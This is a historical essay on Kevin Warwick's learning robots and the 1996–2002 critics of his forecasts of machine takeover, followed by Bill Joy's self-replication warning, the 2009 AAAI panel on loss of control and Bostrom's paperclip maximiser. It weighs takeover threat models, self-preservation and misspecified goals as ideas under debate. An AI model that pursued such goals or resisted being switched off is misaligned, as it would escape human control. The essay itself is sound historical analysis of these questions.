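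People had also fixed everything that the list left out, including the five circumstances, the nine actions and the definition of success, much as Samuel had decided for his checkers program that having more pieces was good. The robots' program could not revise the two rules, so a robot could not develop a different goal. Ashdown and Mitchell, also at Reading, later acknowledged in *Dynamic automata for mobile robot learning* (2005) that critics had found the choice of circumstances arbitrary, and they proposed a set that could change. They described the robots, the sensors and the task of moving around without hitting anything as simple.

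Chance and reinforcement are probably enough to explain the robots' "characters". With a wall on the left, reversing may get a robot clear just as well as turning right. Whichever the robot happens to try first becomes more probable, so the program tends to choose it again and strengthen it further. Two identical robots can therefore acquire different habits from a few early random choices. An observer could not predict those habits, or any single move, but that was because the program chose randomly among nine options, and it is not evidence that the robots had minds.

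In 2019 Warwick drew a broader lesson from it, telling Abram that a learning machine is like a small child, who eventually reaches conclusions the parents did not expect. A robot is even harder to predict, because it senses the world differently from people. He said he had seen machines learn unexpected things, though none had killed anybody. The Dwarfs support Wiener's point that a designer may not foresee a learning machine's habits, but they give little cause for worry, because an engineer could print out all 45 probabilities and see exactly what a Dwarf had learned.

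Some of the robots could also find a charger and dock with it when their batteries ran low, according to Reuters. This was an improvement on Walter's tortoises, for which there is no record of a complete recharging cycle. Warwick's own department programmed the robots to do this. The behaviour could be called self-preservation, the goal he feared machines would acquire, but because it was programmed, it gives no evidence about whether machines will come to protect themselves for their own reasons or would resist someone removing their batteries.

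### Clumps, flocks and leaders

The later Dwarfs also carried infrared transmitters and receivers so that the robots could find each other and exchange information. If several robots transmit at once, their signals can interfere. According to Kelly's thesis, the designers avoided this by giving the signals different frequencies, as radio stations do.

The group behaviour looked more mysterious than the learning. In *Learning Robots*, a short text that accompanied the robots at the Ars Electronica Center in Linz, Austria, Kelly (1997) told visitors that the "small pack" had come to display herd behaviour and to organise group hunting, and that neural networks enabled such robots to learn. The technical papers were less dramatic. In *Flocking by the fusion of sonar and active infrared sensors*, Kelly and Keating (1996) wrote that the robots "have been programmed to flock", which they did by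 reacting directly to what they sensed, without a plan. The published learning method used tables of probabilities.

Some of the robots' behaviour was unplanned, however. Kelly found that without a leader or a common destination, they gathered in a clump and stayed there instead of travelling as a flock, since they had "no motive to go anywhere". The researchers then introduced what Kelly called dynamic leadership, and the clump became a moving flock.

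Clumping is a good small example of group behaviour that is hard to see in the rules for one robot. If every robot follows a rule to stay near its neighbours and none has a destination, they form a heap instead of a flock. This gives some support to what Warwick says about behaviour emerging among machines. His talk of leaders is more misleading, because the robots did not invent leadership to get moving, but were programmed with it by people who had noticed the heap.

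### The lesson sent to Buffalo

The best-known demonstration of the Dwarfs linked a robot called Happy in Buffalo with one called Bashful in Reading. Goldbaum reported in *Robot Teachers*, an article in the University at Buffalo's staff newspaper, that the two took turns as teacher and pupil. Each robot communicated by radio with a personal computer in its laboratory, and the two computers exchanged the messages over the Internet. Keating thought of the link, and the University at Buffalo supplied the computing platform.

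According to Reading's technical papers, a teaching robot transmits the circumstance it was in, the action it tried, and how good the result was. According to Kelly's thesis, the receiving robot then adjusts its own probabilities as if it had tried the action itself. For example, if Bashful has a wall close on its left, turns right and gets clear, it reports this to Happy, which raises its own probability of turning right in that circumstance without having moved. The Buffalo experiment presumably used the same method. There are only 45 combinations of circumstance and action, so a thousand such reports, each with a one-byte score, would fit into less than two kilobytes.

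As the pupil, Happy stood still while it gathered information from Bashful. A few moments later it began to move erratically, and soon it was gliding across the floor and avoiding the cardboard wall around its pen. Then it started bumping into the wall, either because the floor was slippery or because dust had built up on its wheels, and moments later it slowed down. Mohammed Safiuddin, the professor in charge at Buffalo, compared it to a baby learning to walk. Switching off either robot immediately erased everything it had learned from the other.

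In his review of Warwick's book, Andrew argued that researchers can learn things from physical robots that they might miss in a computer simulation, where it is too easy to assume that all objects and conditions are uniform. Happy's dusty wheels are an example, because a programmer would probably have left dust out of a simulation, and the robot would then have learned without trouble.

The public demonstration was limited evidence that one robot had taught another, because Happy could also learn by trial and error and might have learned to avoid the wall without help. To show that the lesson from Reading made a difference, the team would have needed to compare Happy with a similar robot that had no teacher, and neither Goldbaum nor Reuters mentions such a comparison. The laboratory work is better evidence. In *Mutual learning by autonomous mobile robots* (Kelly, Keating and Warwick, 1997),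 two robots learned at the same time, and the one that also received the other's experiences learned faster and more reliably. *Faster learning of control parameters through sharing experiences of autonomous mobile robots* (Kelly and Keating, 1998) found that learning was faster and more repeatable when both robots shared their experiences than when each learned alone.

Kelly and Keating also found that robots sharing experience could use higher learning rates than noise allowed a robot on its own. At a learning rate of one fifth, a single false echo that made driving into the wall look like a success would raise the probability of doing so from 11 to 29 per cent. At a rate of one fiftieth, the same error would raise it only to 13 per cent, but the robot would also learn slowly from its real successes. A second robot supplies more trials, which can correct the error sooner.

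The experiment almost certainly took place on Friday 15 November 1996, although the sources disagree. Reuters reported that it happened that Friday, and a member of a mailing list copied the story into a message the next morning. Goldbaum also wrote that it took place on a Friday. The University at Buffalo's press release, *Classroom Spans The Globe As Robots Learn A Lesson Via The Internet* (1996), is dated 19 September 1996, which was a Thursday. Perhaps the release announced the experiment in advance, or the university's archive has the wrong date. Salon wrote in October 1999 that the experiment had happened "last year", which would mean 1998.

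Warwick told reporters that day that this was "a major breakthrough for machinekind" and the first time a robot had programmed another robot. That was an overstatement, because people had written the program in both robots, including the two rules and the method of learning, and the transmission across the Atlantic only added a set of results to it. Down To Earth's *Robohelp*, a short news item, said more accurately that Happy had received "programming data".

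Three years later Warwick was more modest, telling Salon that it had been "a fairly simple demonstration that robots do learn and adapt". He laughed that he had no idea why the Guinness Book of Records had included it. He still thought it important because it showed that robots "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do". He was only partly right, because although nobody had programmed Happy's particular movements, avoiding the wall was exactly what people wanted it to do.

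The one result that mattered for Warwick's larger argument was that a machine can pass on what it has learned to another almost at once, at any distance and at very little expense. A person who has learned to ride a bicycle cannot send the skill to somebody else, who has to practise as well. Machines can pass on mistakes as easily as skills, so the loyal machines that Andrew counted on might pick up the rebels' faults. But this would have been just as true of two desktop computers, because it concerns copying in general.

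A reporter also asked Warwick whether computers might overtake humanity. He answered that people were "all right for the next 10 years" but that there could be apocalyptic consequences after 15 to 20 years, or from about 2011 to 2016. Happy and Bashful provided no evidence for or against those dates, because a single demonstration of robots avoiding cardboard could not show how quickly machines were progressing towards being able to run armies.

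### Rogerr and the sun

Rogerr was a different kind of machine from the Dwarfs, with a simpler task. Before the race, The Irish Times' *Robot prepares for UK race* reported that it was trying to become the first robot in the world to race in a half-marathon (21 km). It was named after Roger Bannister, the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. Rogerr could only follow, so nobody expected it to win.

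Warwick was to run in front of the robot with an infrared transmitter in a bumbag at his waist. Rogerr would detect the transmitter and steer towards it. If the transmitter was to the left, the robot would turn left until the error in its heading disappeared. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had described this kind of feedback in 1943.

The day of the race was very sunny. Warwick (2000) recalled in *The race to control the robot*, an article for teachers, that the robot kept behind him for a while, then "went hurtling off" towards the sun and hit the kerb. He joked that the students had failed to produce the first robot to run a half-marathon but had produced the first with an athletic injury.

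Tech Monitor told nearly the same story, with damaged wheels. It quoted what Warwick had said to the Times: Rogerr had mistaken the sun for another runner, and it was "pretty stupid". Tech Monitor called Warwick the robot's designer, but he credited a couple of undergraduates to whom the department had set the challenge. He was probably right, since he had little reason to invent them, although blaming students for the crash would also have suited him. Tech Monitor's version suggests that Rogerr went the wrong way from the start, while in Warwick's it ran correctly for a while. Neither account gives the distance it covered.

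The year of the race is uncertain. In September 2000 Warwick described it as something the department had "once" done, so it took place earlier, perhaps by several years.

The sun's infrared was far stronger than the transmitter's, as a rough calculation shows. Bright sunlight delivers about 500 watts of infrared to every square metre of ground. If the transmitter gave out one watt of infrared equally in all directions, at two metres it would be spread over a sphere of about 50 square metres, or 0.02 watts per square metre. The sun would then be about 25,000 times as strong. Aiming a beam backwards at the robot, or putting a filter over the sensor, would narrow the gap but might well not close it.

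Engineers had a standard way to stop sunlight from interfering with infrared signals. A television remote control works in daylight because its infrared light flashes at a particular rate and the receiver filters out steady light. The Dwarfs' infrared system similarly distinguished signals by frequency. This method might not have been enough for Rogerr, because very strong sunlight can still swamp a detector. But the fault was in how Rogerr recognised its target, so it is weak evidence about the limits of robots in general, or even of other robots in the same building.

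The crash was also a small example of the problem with goals that Wiener had described in 1960. The students wanted a robot that followed Warwick, but they built one that followed a strong source of infrared. Indoors or under cloud, this made no difference, but in sunlight Rogerr followed the infrared instead of Warwick. Nobody was in danger, because the robot was small and the kerb soon stopped it. The same error would be more serious in a large or fast machine, though a harmless crash cannot show how likely such a machine is to have it.

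Rogerr had no bearing on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Nobody reported that it learned anything, and its only aim was the one its builders gave it. Even a perfect run would have shown only that its batteries lasted and that its sensor could track a bumbag for 21 km. Scientific American reports that robots have since run half-marathons, and this has not settled the question either. Warwick said that "you don't have to be very intelligent to run a half-marathon". If he was right, the race could provide almost no evidence for or against his forecast, although critics later held the crash against him.

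## Why journalists and AI researchers dismissed Warwick, 1996 to 2002

Swain reported in December 1998 that many British journalists and Japanese television cameras were there when Rogerr ran into the kerb. Warwick had wanted the attention and clearly enjoyed it. Over the next two years, a technology news site, a mocking website and the committee of Britain's largest society of AI researchers all told the public not to rely on him. They had some good reasons, but most of these were reasons to distrust Warwick, and even together they did not settle whether machines might take over.

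### The chip in Warwick's arm

The chip Warwick carried in his arm in August 1998 made news around the world. Part of the British press was scornful, and even his daughter called him crazy. According to Salon, The Guardian called the implant "a stunt in cybernetics", and the Glasgow Herald described him as a publicity-hungry scientist looking for funding with his party tricks.

Warwick told Abram in 2019 that he had not expected so much news coverage. He remembered a group at Sussex University complaining about his "publicity machine", which he said was his 16-year-old daughter, who had finished her exams and had nothing to do. She photocopied some notes about the chip and sent them to newspapers. His department was also working on a computer system that remixed pop songs. Warwick thought its creativity would impress people, but hardly anyone was interested.

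This defence is fair up to a point, since editors chose the chip over the music. However, Warwick also recalled that when his team argued about who should have the implant, somebody suggested an attractive research assistant, with the media in mind. Months after his doctor had removed the chip, Warwick insisted on giving Swain a tour of the building with it mounted on a piece of card, so that doors opened and a voice said hello. He did seek publicity, and a chip that worked as a door pass deserved little of it and was not evidence about whether machines would take over.

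### The Register and Kevin Warwick Watch

The Register, a British technology news site, was fairly polite at first. Its October 1999 article *World's first cyborg* called Warwick's academic pedigree "impeccable". But the site's staff could find no academic papers to support his more futuristic experiments, and he had not answered four phone calls and two emails in four days.

The politeness did not last. The Register named Warwick Captain Cyborg and had run at least eleven articles about him by March 2001. In one of them, *Captain Cyborg* (2001), it offered to take back all the bad things it had said if he would explain how his next implant was supposed to work. In *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg* (2001), it justified the campaign by saying that the BBC, CNN and The Times had all taken him at his word, and that academics in his field had written in after the first article,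 delighted that somebody was asking questions. In February 2000 the site listed his failed experiments. It also reported that some of his peers wanted the British Association to drop him from its list of competent spokespeople.

The best insult came from Blay Whitby of Sussex University, who compared Warwick to the people who for centuries had strapped feathered wings to their arms and jumped off towers. Nobody regarded the results as serious progress towards flight, he said, and he thought the public should listen to serious scientists and ignore the "tower jumpers". He may have been right about Warwick's experiments. But the tower jumpers were wrong only about the method. People did eventually fly, so anyone in the Middle Ages who concluded from the jumpers' failures that human flight was impossible was also mistaken.

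Dave Green, co-editor of the technology newsletter NTK, ran a website called Kevin Warwick Watch. Wired, which had put Warwick on its February 2000 cover and given him seven pages, later published an article about his critics. According to Techdirt's *Wired Discovers the Kevin Warwick Watch*, most of that article seemed to be about Green's site. In a BBC article, *Why I'm not impressed with Professor Cyborg*, Green (2002) wrote that Warwick's genius was for headlines, and that newspaper stories leave out the hypothesis, method and results readers need to judge an experiment. This complaint is more useful than most of the jokes about Warwick because it applies to every demonstration that reaches the public through the press, including successful ones.

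### Who was right about the second implant

Warwick's second implant was to connect to a nerve in his arm. He told Salon in 1999 that he might record the nerve signals that accompanied an emotion, play them back later, and perhaps send feelings to his wife, who would also have an implant. The Register promised to eat its hat if a signal sent into his arm produced anything but a sharp reflex. Warwick acknowledged in *Don's Diary* that other critics expected the electrodes to pick up only a mish-mash of signals. The diary ends with the kind of teaser that annoyed his critics. It stops just as he moves his fingers and the team looks at the monitor, and readers who wanted the result had to get his book *I, Cyborg*.

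After the operation in 2002, the signals were clear enough to work a robot hand from across the Atlantic, so the critics who had predicted a useless mish-mash were wrong. The Register had also questioned what use the signals could be. Warwick told Abram that by 2019 five or six paralysed people had used the same kind of implant to control things such as a robot hand or a cursor.

The Register's scepticism seems to have been justified. Warwick described feeling pulses of current when his wife closed her hand, but he did not describe a computer replaying a movement of his own fingers. His more ambitious hopes fared worst. Green compared the link with his wife to primitive Morse code and asked why Warwick thought that the nerves of the arm control moods.

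None of this affects Warwick's warning, because he proposed the implants as a remedy for a robot takeover, and the threat could be real even if the remedy failed.

### The Christmas Lectures

The Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its 2000 Christmas Lectures, a series Michael Faraday began in 1825 to present science to young people. According to Times Higher Education's *The prophet speaks* (2000), the Institution's pamphlet about him quoted Gillian Anderson, an actress in *The X-Files*, calling him "Britain's leading prophet of the robot age".

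Complaints arrived months before the lectures. The Register's *Waking up to Warwick* (2000) printed the standard reply from Susan Greenfield, the head of the Institution, who wrote that she could not reverse the decision but was taking the complaints seriously. She added that lecturers often spoke outside their own area, as she had when she lectured on language.

The Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour (SSAISB), which described itself as Britain's largest and oldest AI society, protested publicly on 21 December. Writing for its committee, Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, complained that AI researchers could not win, because the mathematician Roger Penrose said computers would never be intelligent while Warwick said robots would soon be intelligent enough to take over. Colton called both men "computologers", who exploited computer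 science as astrologers exploit astronomy. He wrote that Warwick's opinions were far from the majority view in AI, and that giving him influence through the lectures was a danger to the public perception of science. Colton also thought that the 1998 implant had trivialised serious technology such as pacemakers.

The Institution had received 28 complaints, according to Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000). Alan Winter, its director of operations, said that a number of them looked remarkably similar, so they may represent fewer than 28 independent opinions. He defended Warwick as a respected academic and a good communicator, and said the lectures were meant to enthuse young people, not to showcase Warwick's research. He added that a certain sector of robotics "has it in for Kevin". Warwick replied that the lectures were meant to excite people about science.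 The SSAISB committee had considered complaining to the advertising regulator about the Institution's description of him as an AI expert, but decided against it.

Colton admitted that Warwick probably would not tell the children that robots would enslave them in their 50s, so the protest was more about Warwick's standing than about what he was going to say. Ralph Rayner wrote to Times Higher Education that he had attended all the lectures with his youngest son and found them balanced and thought-provoking. He is only one witness, but he had heard the whole series, which the committee had not done when it decided to protest.

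The SSAISB had good reason to deny that Warwick spoke for AI. He was a professor of cybernetics, and students of cybernetics and AI had trained separately for decades. But this does not show that he was wrong. AI researchers had no special knowledge of how armies and stock exchanges would use machines, and his argument depended on that at least as much as on how the machines worked.

### How much a failed demonstration proves

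The objection about clumsy robots came mainly from journalists and audiences, and Colton's article did not mention it. The Register joked in *Captain Cyborg's media monkey business back* (2001) that Warwick's robot experiments were as entrenched in reality as his predictions about the end of mankind. A former student told the site that Warwick's lectures on the future of mankind always drew disbelieving laughs.

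Warwick replied in an interview with Salon that some computer scientists had their "head in the sand" if they thought people could always determine what a program would do. This is a reasonable reply to Samuel's old argument that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, but it does not address the objection that the robots could barely get round a pen.

We can use invented numbers to estimate how far a crash should change a listener's mind. Suppose that before the race she gives a 10 per cent chance to the forecast that robots will reach human level within 15 years. Robots built by students often fail in public, so she thinks a failure is 90 per cent likely if the forecast is true and 95 per cent likely if it is false.

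Now imagine 1,000 such cases. The forecast is true in 100 of them, and the robot fails in 90 of those. It is false in the other 900, and the robot fails in 855. After seeing a failure, the listener knows that she is in one of 945 cases, and the forecast is true in 90 of them, or about 9.5 per cent. The crash has moved her by half a percentage point. In general,

new probability = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b),

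where p is her probability beforehand, a is the chance of seeing the evidence if the forecast is true, and b is the chance of seeing it if the forecast is false. Evidence has a large effect only when a and b are far apart.

Suppose a listener gives a 10 per cent chance to the forecast that robots will reach human level in 15 years, so that it is true in 100 cases out of 1,000. If the forecast were true, one might expect that after five years some robot could clear the table in a kitchen it had never encountered before. If the chance that no robot can do this by then is 40 per cent when the forecast is true and 80 per cent when it is false, the milestone is missed in 40 of the 100 true cases and 720 of the 900 false ones. The forecast is then true in 40 of the 760 cases where the milestone is missed, so missing it lowers the listener's confidence from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

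Even if Warwick's robots failed more than once, ten independent failures of the first kind would bring the probability down only to about 6 per cent, a smaller change than one missing milestone produced. Failures from a single workshop are also not independent, because the same students may make the same mistake with the same sensor.

A success would have been more informative than a failure. On the same figures, the robot succeeds in 10 of the true cases and 45 of the false ones, so a success would raise the probability from 10 to about 18 per cent. This overstates how much a success by Rogerr would have shown, because its task needed hardly any intelligence, but it explains why an audience should ask how many attempts failed before the one it is watching.

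The calculation applies only to the date. A crash is equally likely whether or not machines more intelligent than people would be dangerous, so for that claim a equals b and the probability does not change. To settle the argument about dates, the two sides needed to agree on milestones in advance, but neither seems to have proposed any.

### Papers and headlines

In 2001 The Register questioned Warwick's claim to have published over 300 academic papers, because its search for papers by any Kevin Warwick had found fewer than 50. Times Higher Education had repeated his figure in a profile without comment. Warwick and The Register may both have been honest, since a journalist's search could easily have missed conference papers and older work. By 2002 Green, who had little patience with Warwick, conceded that *I, Cyborg* documented his output "in almost excruciating detail".

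The number of papers Warwick had published matters less than either side supposed. Most listeners could not check his reasoning and had to decide how far to trust a professor's word, so his record was relevant to them. But 300 papers about controllers and sensors would not show that machines will enslave people, and someone with no papers might still have a sound argument. The Register's original complaint was better, because the publication had asked for papers about the particular experiments Warwick was publicising.

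Warwick's other work also drew criticism. In August 2000 newspapers reported his finding that watching television could raise a person's IQ, while listening to classical music and talking to friends lowered it. The Register called the study a farce and noted that it was useful publicity for his new book, *QI*. Green pointed out that in 2002 Warwick could have shown his nerve signals moving a robot arm on the other side of the office, but he flew to New York, which made a better photograph. A review of *I, Cyborg* in The Independent called his work a sideshow that news desks loved.

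Warwick had two replies to the charge that he sought publicity. He told The Guardian in 2001 that putting himself out on a limb probably made a few people jealous. This reply is no better than the charge, because envious critics can still be right. In *I, Cyborg*, according to Green, he presented himself as a communicator who cared so much about science that he had to reach the public by any means he could. This defence is stronger than it sounds, because anyone who sincerely believed that machines were about to enslave humanity would also try to get into the newspapers, so seeking publicity is weak evidence of insincerity.

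If Warwick would have made dramatic forecasts with or without good evidence, then his making them is not evidence that they were right, and listeners have to judge his arguments instead. Those arguments were in print by 1997, and the jokes about his arm did not address them.

Warwick's own later account gives a more serious reason to distrust him than the trip to New York. He told Abram that the electrodes for his second implant had not been approved for human use, and that to get them he signed a note saying his team would not use them on people. He was already discussing with a neurosurgeon how to do that. Green joked in 2002 that the electrodes were obtained surreptitiously and intended for cats. The broken promise is a reason to doubt Warwick's word, but like the trip, it does not affect his argument about armies and networks.

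### The plot of a film

Colton observed that the story of robot masters had always sold well, "from War of the Worlds to Terminator", although the invaders in *The War of the Worlds* are Martians, not robots. The Register described Warwick as a professor who "lives in a film". Warwick did little to discourage the comparison, telling Salon that his work was "like creating science fiction". Green noted that he looked like the Terminator on the cover of *I, Cyborg*.

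Resembling fiction does not make a warning less likely to be true, just as films about epidemics do not make epidemics less likely. Writers choose plots because they are exciting, and exciting things are sometimes true. The resemblance can explain why people enjoy a warning, and perhaps why they believe it too readily. It may also explain where Warwick got the idea, since he told Swain that he had grown up reading H. G. Wells and Michael Crichton, whose science fiction he considered sensible.

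The Register's own coverage shows how the comparison could mislead. In January 2001 it mocked the BBC for asking Warwick about a guard robot from Thailand, a gun and a small video camera on a movable platform that could "shoot at will" or wait for an order over the Internet. Warwick said that things could always go wrong, and that even if people introduced laws like those in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid robots to harm humans, robots would find ways round them. The site replied that Asimov wrote science fiction and that the film *RoboCop* had inspired the guard. Both statements may be true, but somebody had apparently connected a real gun to a camera. A device like that could shoot the wrong person without being intelligent, which was close to Wiener's warning. The site dismissed one of Warwick's more sensible remarks as science fiction.

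### Embarrassed colleagues

Some critics worried mainly that Warwick made them or their field look bad. A 1997 graduate of Warwick's department told The Register that he had missed out on a job because the interviewer, who had read Warwick, thought a degree in cybernetics belonged to fiction. He planned to remove the word from his CV, although he had studied control theory, feedback and real-time systems. An anonymous former colleague called Warwick a nice man who embarrassed people with cybernetics in their degree titles and sometimes let other people's work pass as his own. E. Shaun Russell, writing on a mailing list for enthusiasts of futuristic technology in December 2000, thought that people like Warwick would damage the public's view of such technology as much as Luddites did.

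These letters are a biased sample, because people who admired Warwick had little reason to write to a site that called him Captain Cyborg. The harm was probably still real. British AI researchers also had reason to fear exaggerated promises, because support for their field had fallen after Lighthill's report in the 1970s.

But the graduate would have lost the job whether or not Warwick's forecast was true, so the loss is no evidence about the forecast. It does show that the critics had something at stake. If readers should be wary of Warwick because alarming forecasts sold his books, they should also be a little wary of researchers whose reputations depended on the public not being alarmed.

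### A majority that made no forecasts

Expert opinion is better evidence than any of this, because an outsider should usually doubt a claim that most people who understand the subject reject. Colton said twice that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's view, but he cited no survey. When Michie polled computer scientists in 1972, only about half rated the risk of an eventual takeover as negligible, though that poll was small and nearly thirty years old by the time Colton made his claim.

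It also matters whether the majority rejected Warwick's prediction or simply made no forecast. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 10 expect a takeover, 20 are confident that it will not happen, and 70 make no forecast. Colton could then say correctly that 90 per cent do not share Warwick's prediction, although only 20 per cent reject it. A reader reassured by the 90 per cent would be mistaking the 70 researchers who make no forecast for people who expect no takeover.

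Colton gave a reason to think many researchers were in the silent group. He wrote that, to discourage people such as Warwick, "we refrain from making predictions about the long-term ...". They worked instead on programs that proved theorems, harmonised melodies, found protein structures and beat chess grandmasters. Their modesty was understandable after the forecasts by Simon and the researchers in Life. But people who decline to make long-term predictions cannot also have a majority view about the long term, except that nobody knows. That view counts equally against Warwick's confidence and the confidence of anyone who was sure he was wrong.

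AI researchers' silence was also an odd way to discourage Warwick. Journalists who wanted to know what robots would be like in 2050 could get an answer from him but not from a cautious researcher. The Register reported that the BBC's online news team had promised to stop using him as a "walking-talking quote machine" and then went back to him. The most prominent forecasts therefore came from the people least troubled by uncertainty. If AI researchers had been willing to give forecasts with a wide margin of error, saying, for example, that they thought human-level machines unlikely before 2050 but would not rule them out, the public would have had something to compare with Warwick's dates.

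Warwick did not answer the majority directly. He suggested in his Times Higher Education profile that it was arrogant to argue that humans would always be more intelligent than machines. Few of his critics in AI needed to hold that view to disagree with him, since they could expect machines to become more intelligent than people some day and still reject a date of 2010 or a future of labour camps.

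In October 2000 Mark Bishop, a colleague in Warwick's department, was due to give a public talk arguing that computers cannot become conscious. The Register's *Colleague kicks Captain Cyborg in the nuts* (2000) presented this as a blow to Warwick, who it said had made a media career out of claiming the opposite. Bishop's argument may have contradicted some of Warwick's remarks about robot emotions, but it did not undermine his argument that machines could take over. Warwick had allowed that machines might never be conscious, and an automatic missile system could start a war without feeling anything.

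Colton wrote that the last thing his committee wanted was to silence Warwick, and that the public needed a reasoned debate. But in his short article he did not discuss whether governments would hand decisions to fast machines, or whether people could switch off a network they depended on. Andrew had examined Warwick's case in detail the year before and accepted parts of it, but his review appeared in a cybernetics journal that few newspaper readers would have seen.

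Times Higher Education reported that the SSAISB committee was considering going further, with a "robots won't rule" conference to tackle Warwick's main claim. That title was a long-term prediction, bolder than the society's policy allowed. It is unclear whether the conference took place. The society was already organising a conference on emotion, creativity, consciousness and society, and Andrew (2002), in *AISB '02 Convention*, gives the theme of its 2002 convention as "Logic, Language, and Learning".

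The society's meetings in April 2009, at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, included a symposium on the public understanding of AI. AI and Society's *Call for papers* gives its title as *Killer robots or friendly fridges*. The organisers' announcement, which Moral Machines (2008) reproduced, described worries about robots taking over the world as "ill-informed" and contrasted people's fears of crazed super-brains with "toasters that still burn the bread". Like the robot in the kerb, a toaster that burns bread is poor evidence about the distant future.

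## The warning moves from robots to software, 2000 to 2024

In April 2000, two months after putting Warwick on its cover, Wired published a warning from Bill Joy, who was much harder to mock than Warwick. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company he had helped found, and had worked on the Unix operating system, the Java programming language and several microprocessors. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species.

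### Joy's essay on machines that copy themselves

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil say in a hotel bar that people would become robots or fuse with them. A passage quoted in Kurzweil's next book troubled him even more. It described people leaving more and more decisions to machines, because the machines made better ones, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Warwick had used much the same argument about armies and the Internet. Joy then learned that the passage came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. He called Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the reasoning still needed an answer.

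Joy's own argument was that machines could copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but "one bot can become many". If a machine copies itself once a day and every copy does the same, there are 1,024 machines after ten days and about a billion after thirty. Joy also thought these technologies would be easier to misuse than nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and closely guarded information. An individual or small group might need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies.

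Robots are the weakest of Joy's three examples because a robot would need motors, batteries and chips from many factories to reproduce, whereas a bacterium can find everything it needs in a drop of broth. Joy treated software, the subject of most later warnings, as fairly harmless. Programs already copied themselves across networks in 2000, but he thought this could at worst disable a machine or a network.

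Joy's argument about unreliable machines was more original. He had spent 20 years trying to make computers dependable, and they were "not nearly there yet". He thought it arrogant to design a replacement for humanity when engineers struggled to make relatively simple things work. Warwick's critics had found a robot's crash reassuring, but such failures made Joy more worried. Both inferences can be sound, because a crash is evidence both that a machine is not very capable and that its designers do not fully control it. The failures become dangerous only if engineers make machines more powerful faster than they make them reliable.

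Joy wanted people to give up research that was too dangerous, a policy he called relinquishment. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by an international ban in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly expanded its own programme, which shows how difficult relinquishment would be. Joy admitted that commercial technologies would be even harder to inspect.

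The essay attracted considerable attention. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, noted in his reply that Joy had taken the same worries to CNN and the Aspen Institute. John Seely Brown of Xerox and Paul Duguid of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that Joy had extrapolated the technology but ignored how society responds to dangers, with laws, protests and new habits. They thought robots were held back mainly by their lack of a social life, because people learn language and common sense from one another. Kurzweil objected that banning whole fields would drive the work underground, and pointed out that defences had so far kept up with computer viruses.

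Brown and Duguid were right that Joy's timetable left out a great deal. Joy thought the breakthrough needed for molecular machines that could build almost anything was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody had built such machines by 2020. Brown and Duguid's reply is less comforting about a danger that develops faster than laws and habits can respond, which was Wiener's original worry. Kurzweil's example of computer viruses applies only where defenders can recover from the first attack and learn from it.

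### The AAAI panel and the "revolt of killer robots"

AI researchers examined the question formally in 2008 and 2009. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, appointed a panel of 25 researchers led by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its assigned topics included the possible loss of human control over intelligent computers. Most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975.

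*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panellists nevertheless agreed that more research into understanding and verifying the full range of a complex system's behaviour would be valuable. The group that dealt with control also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

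The interim report did not give that explanation. It came closest in remarking that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing, which bears on when dangerous machines might arrive but not on whether they would be safe. The panel was also less united than its summary suggests. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on a computer science blog, reports that David McAllester, who chaired the group on control, said computers might outthink humans within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually.

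The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) reported that the researchers generally discounted centralised superintelligences, meaning machines far more intelligent than people in nearly every field. They agreed, however, that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, recalled in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017) that a journalist, he thought from the Sunday Times, had telephoned to ask whether it surprised him that the AAAI was meeting to discuss robot ethics. Winfield said it did not. He and the journalist agreed that scientists behaving responsibly made a dull story, so he did not expect to see it in print. That Sunday it appeared under a headline about scientists fearing a revolt of killer robots, and he spent the next couple of days explaining on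 the radio that they had no such fear.

*Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots* (Arlidge, 2009) described a "secret meeting" of worried scientists and mentioned the Terminator films, but further down it reported that the scientists had dismissed fears of self-improving robots as fanciful. Its headline was the opposite of what the panel concluded. Winfield's version, however, is a little too mild, since the AAAI had asked the panel to study loss of control as well as ethics.

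In slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist to the panel. About five years after the panel, many researchers felt differently, chiefly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". Until then, engineers writing planning and reasoning programs had assumed that something else would supply the sights and sounds. Perception was one of the abilities that Moravec had found hard to give machines in 1988, and its absence had reassured many people. Selman admitted that researchers had not predicted the progress, which came mainly from running neural networks on much more computing power and data. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced a new long-term research project to the panel.

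### Bad goals without malice

By this time, those giving the warning had largely stopped talking about rebellion. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University, imagined a superintelligence whose main goal was to make paperclips, and which therefore turned first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The machine does not hate anyone, but it can use the materials that people are made of and depend on. The example is deliberately silly. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), it works partly because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, arouse almost no feeling.

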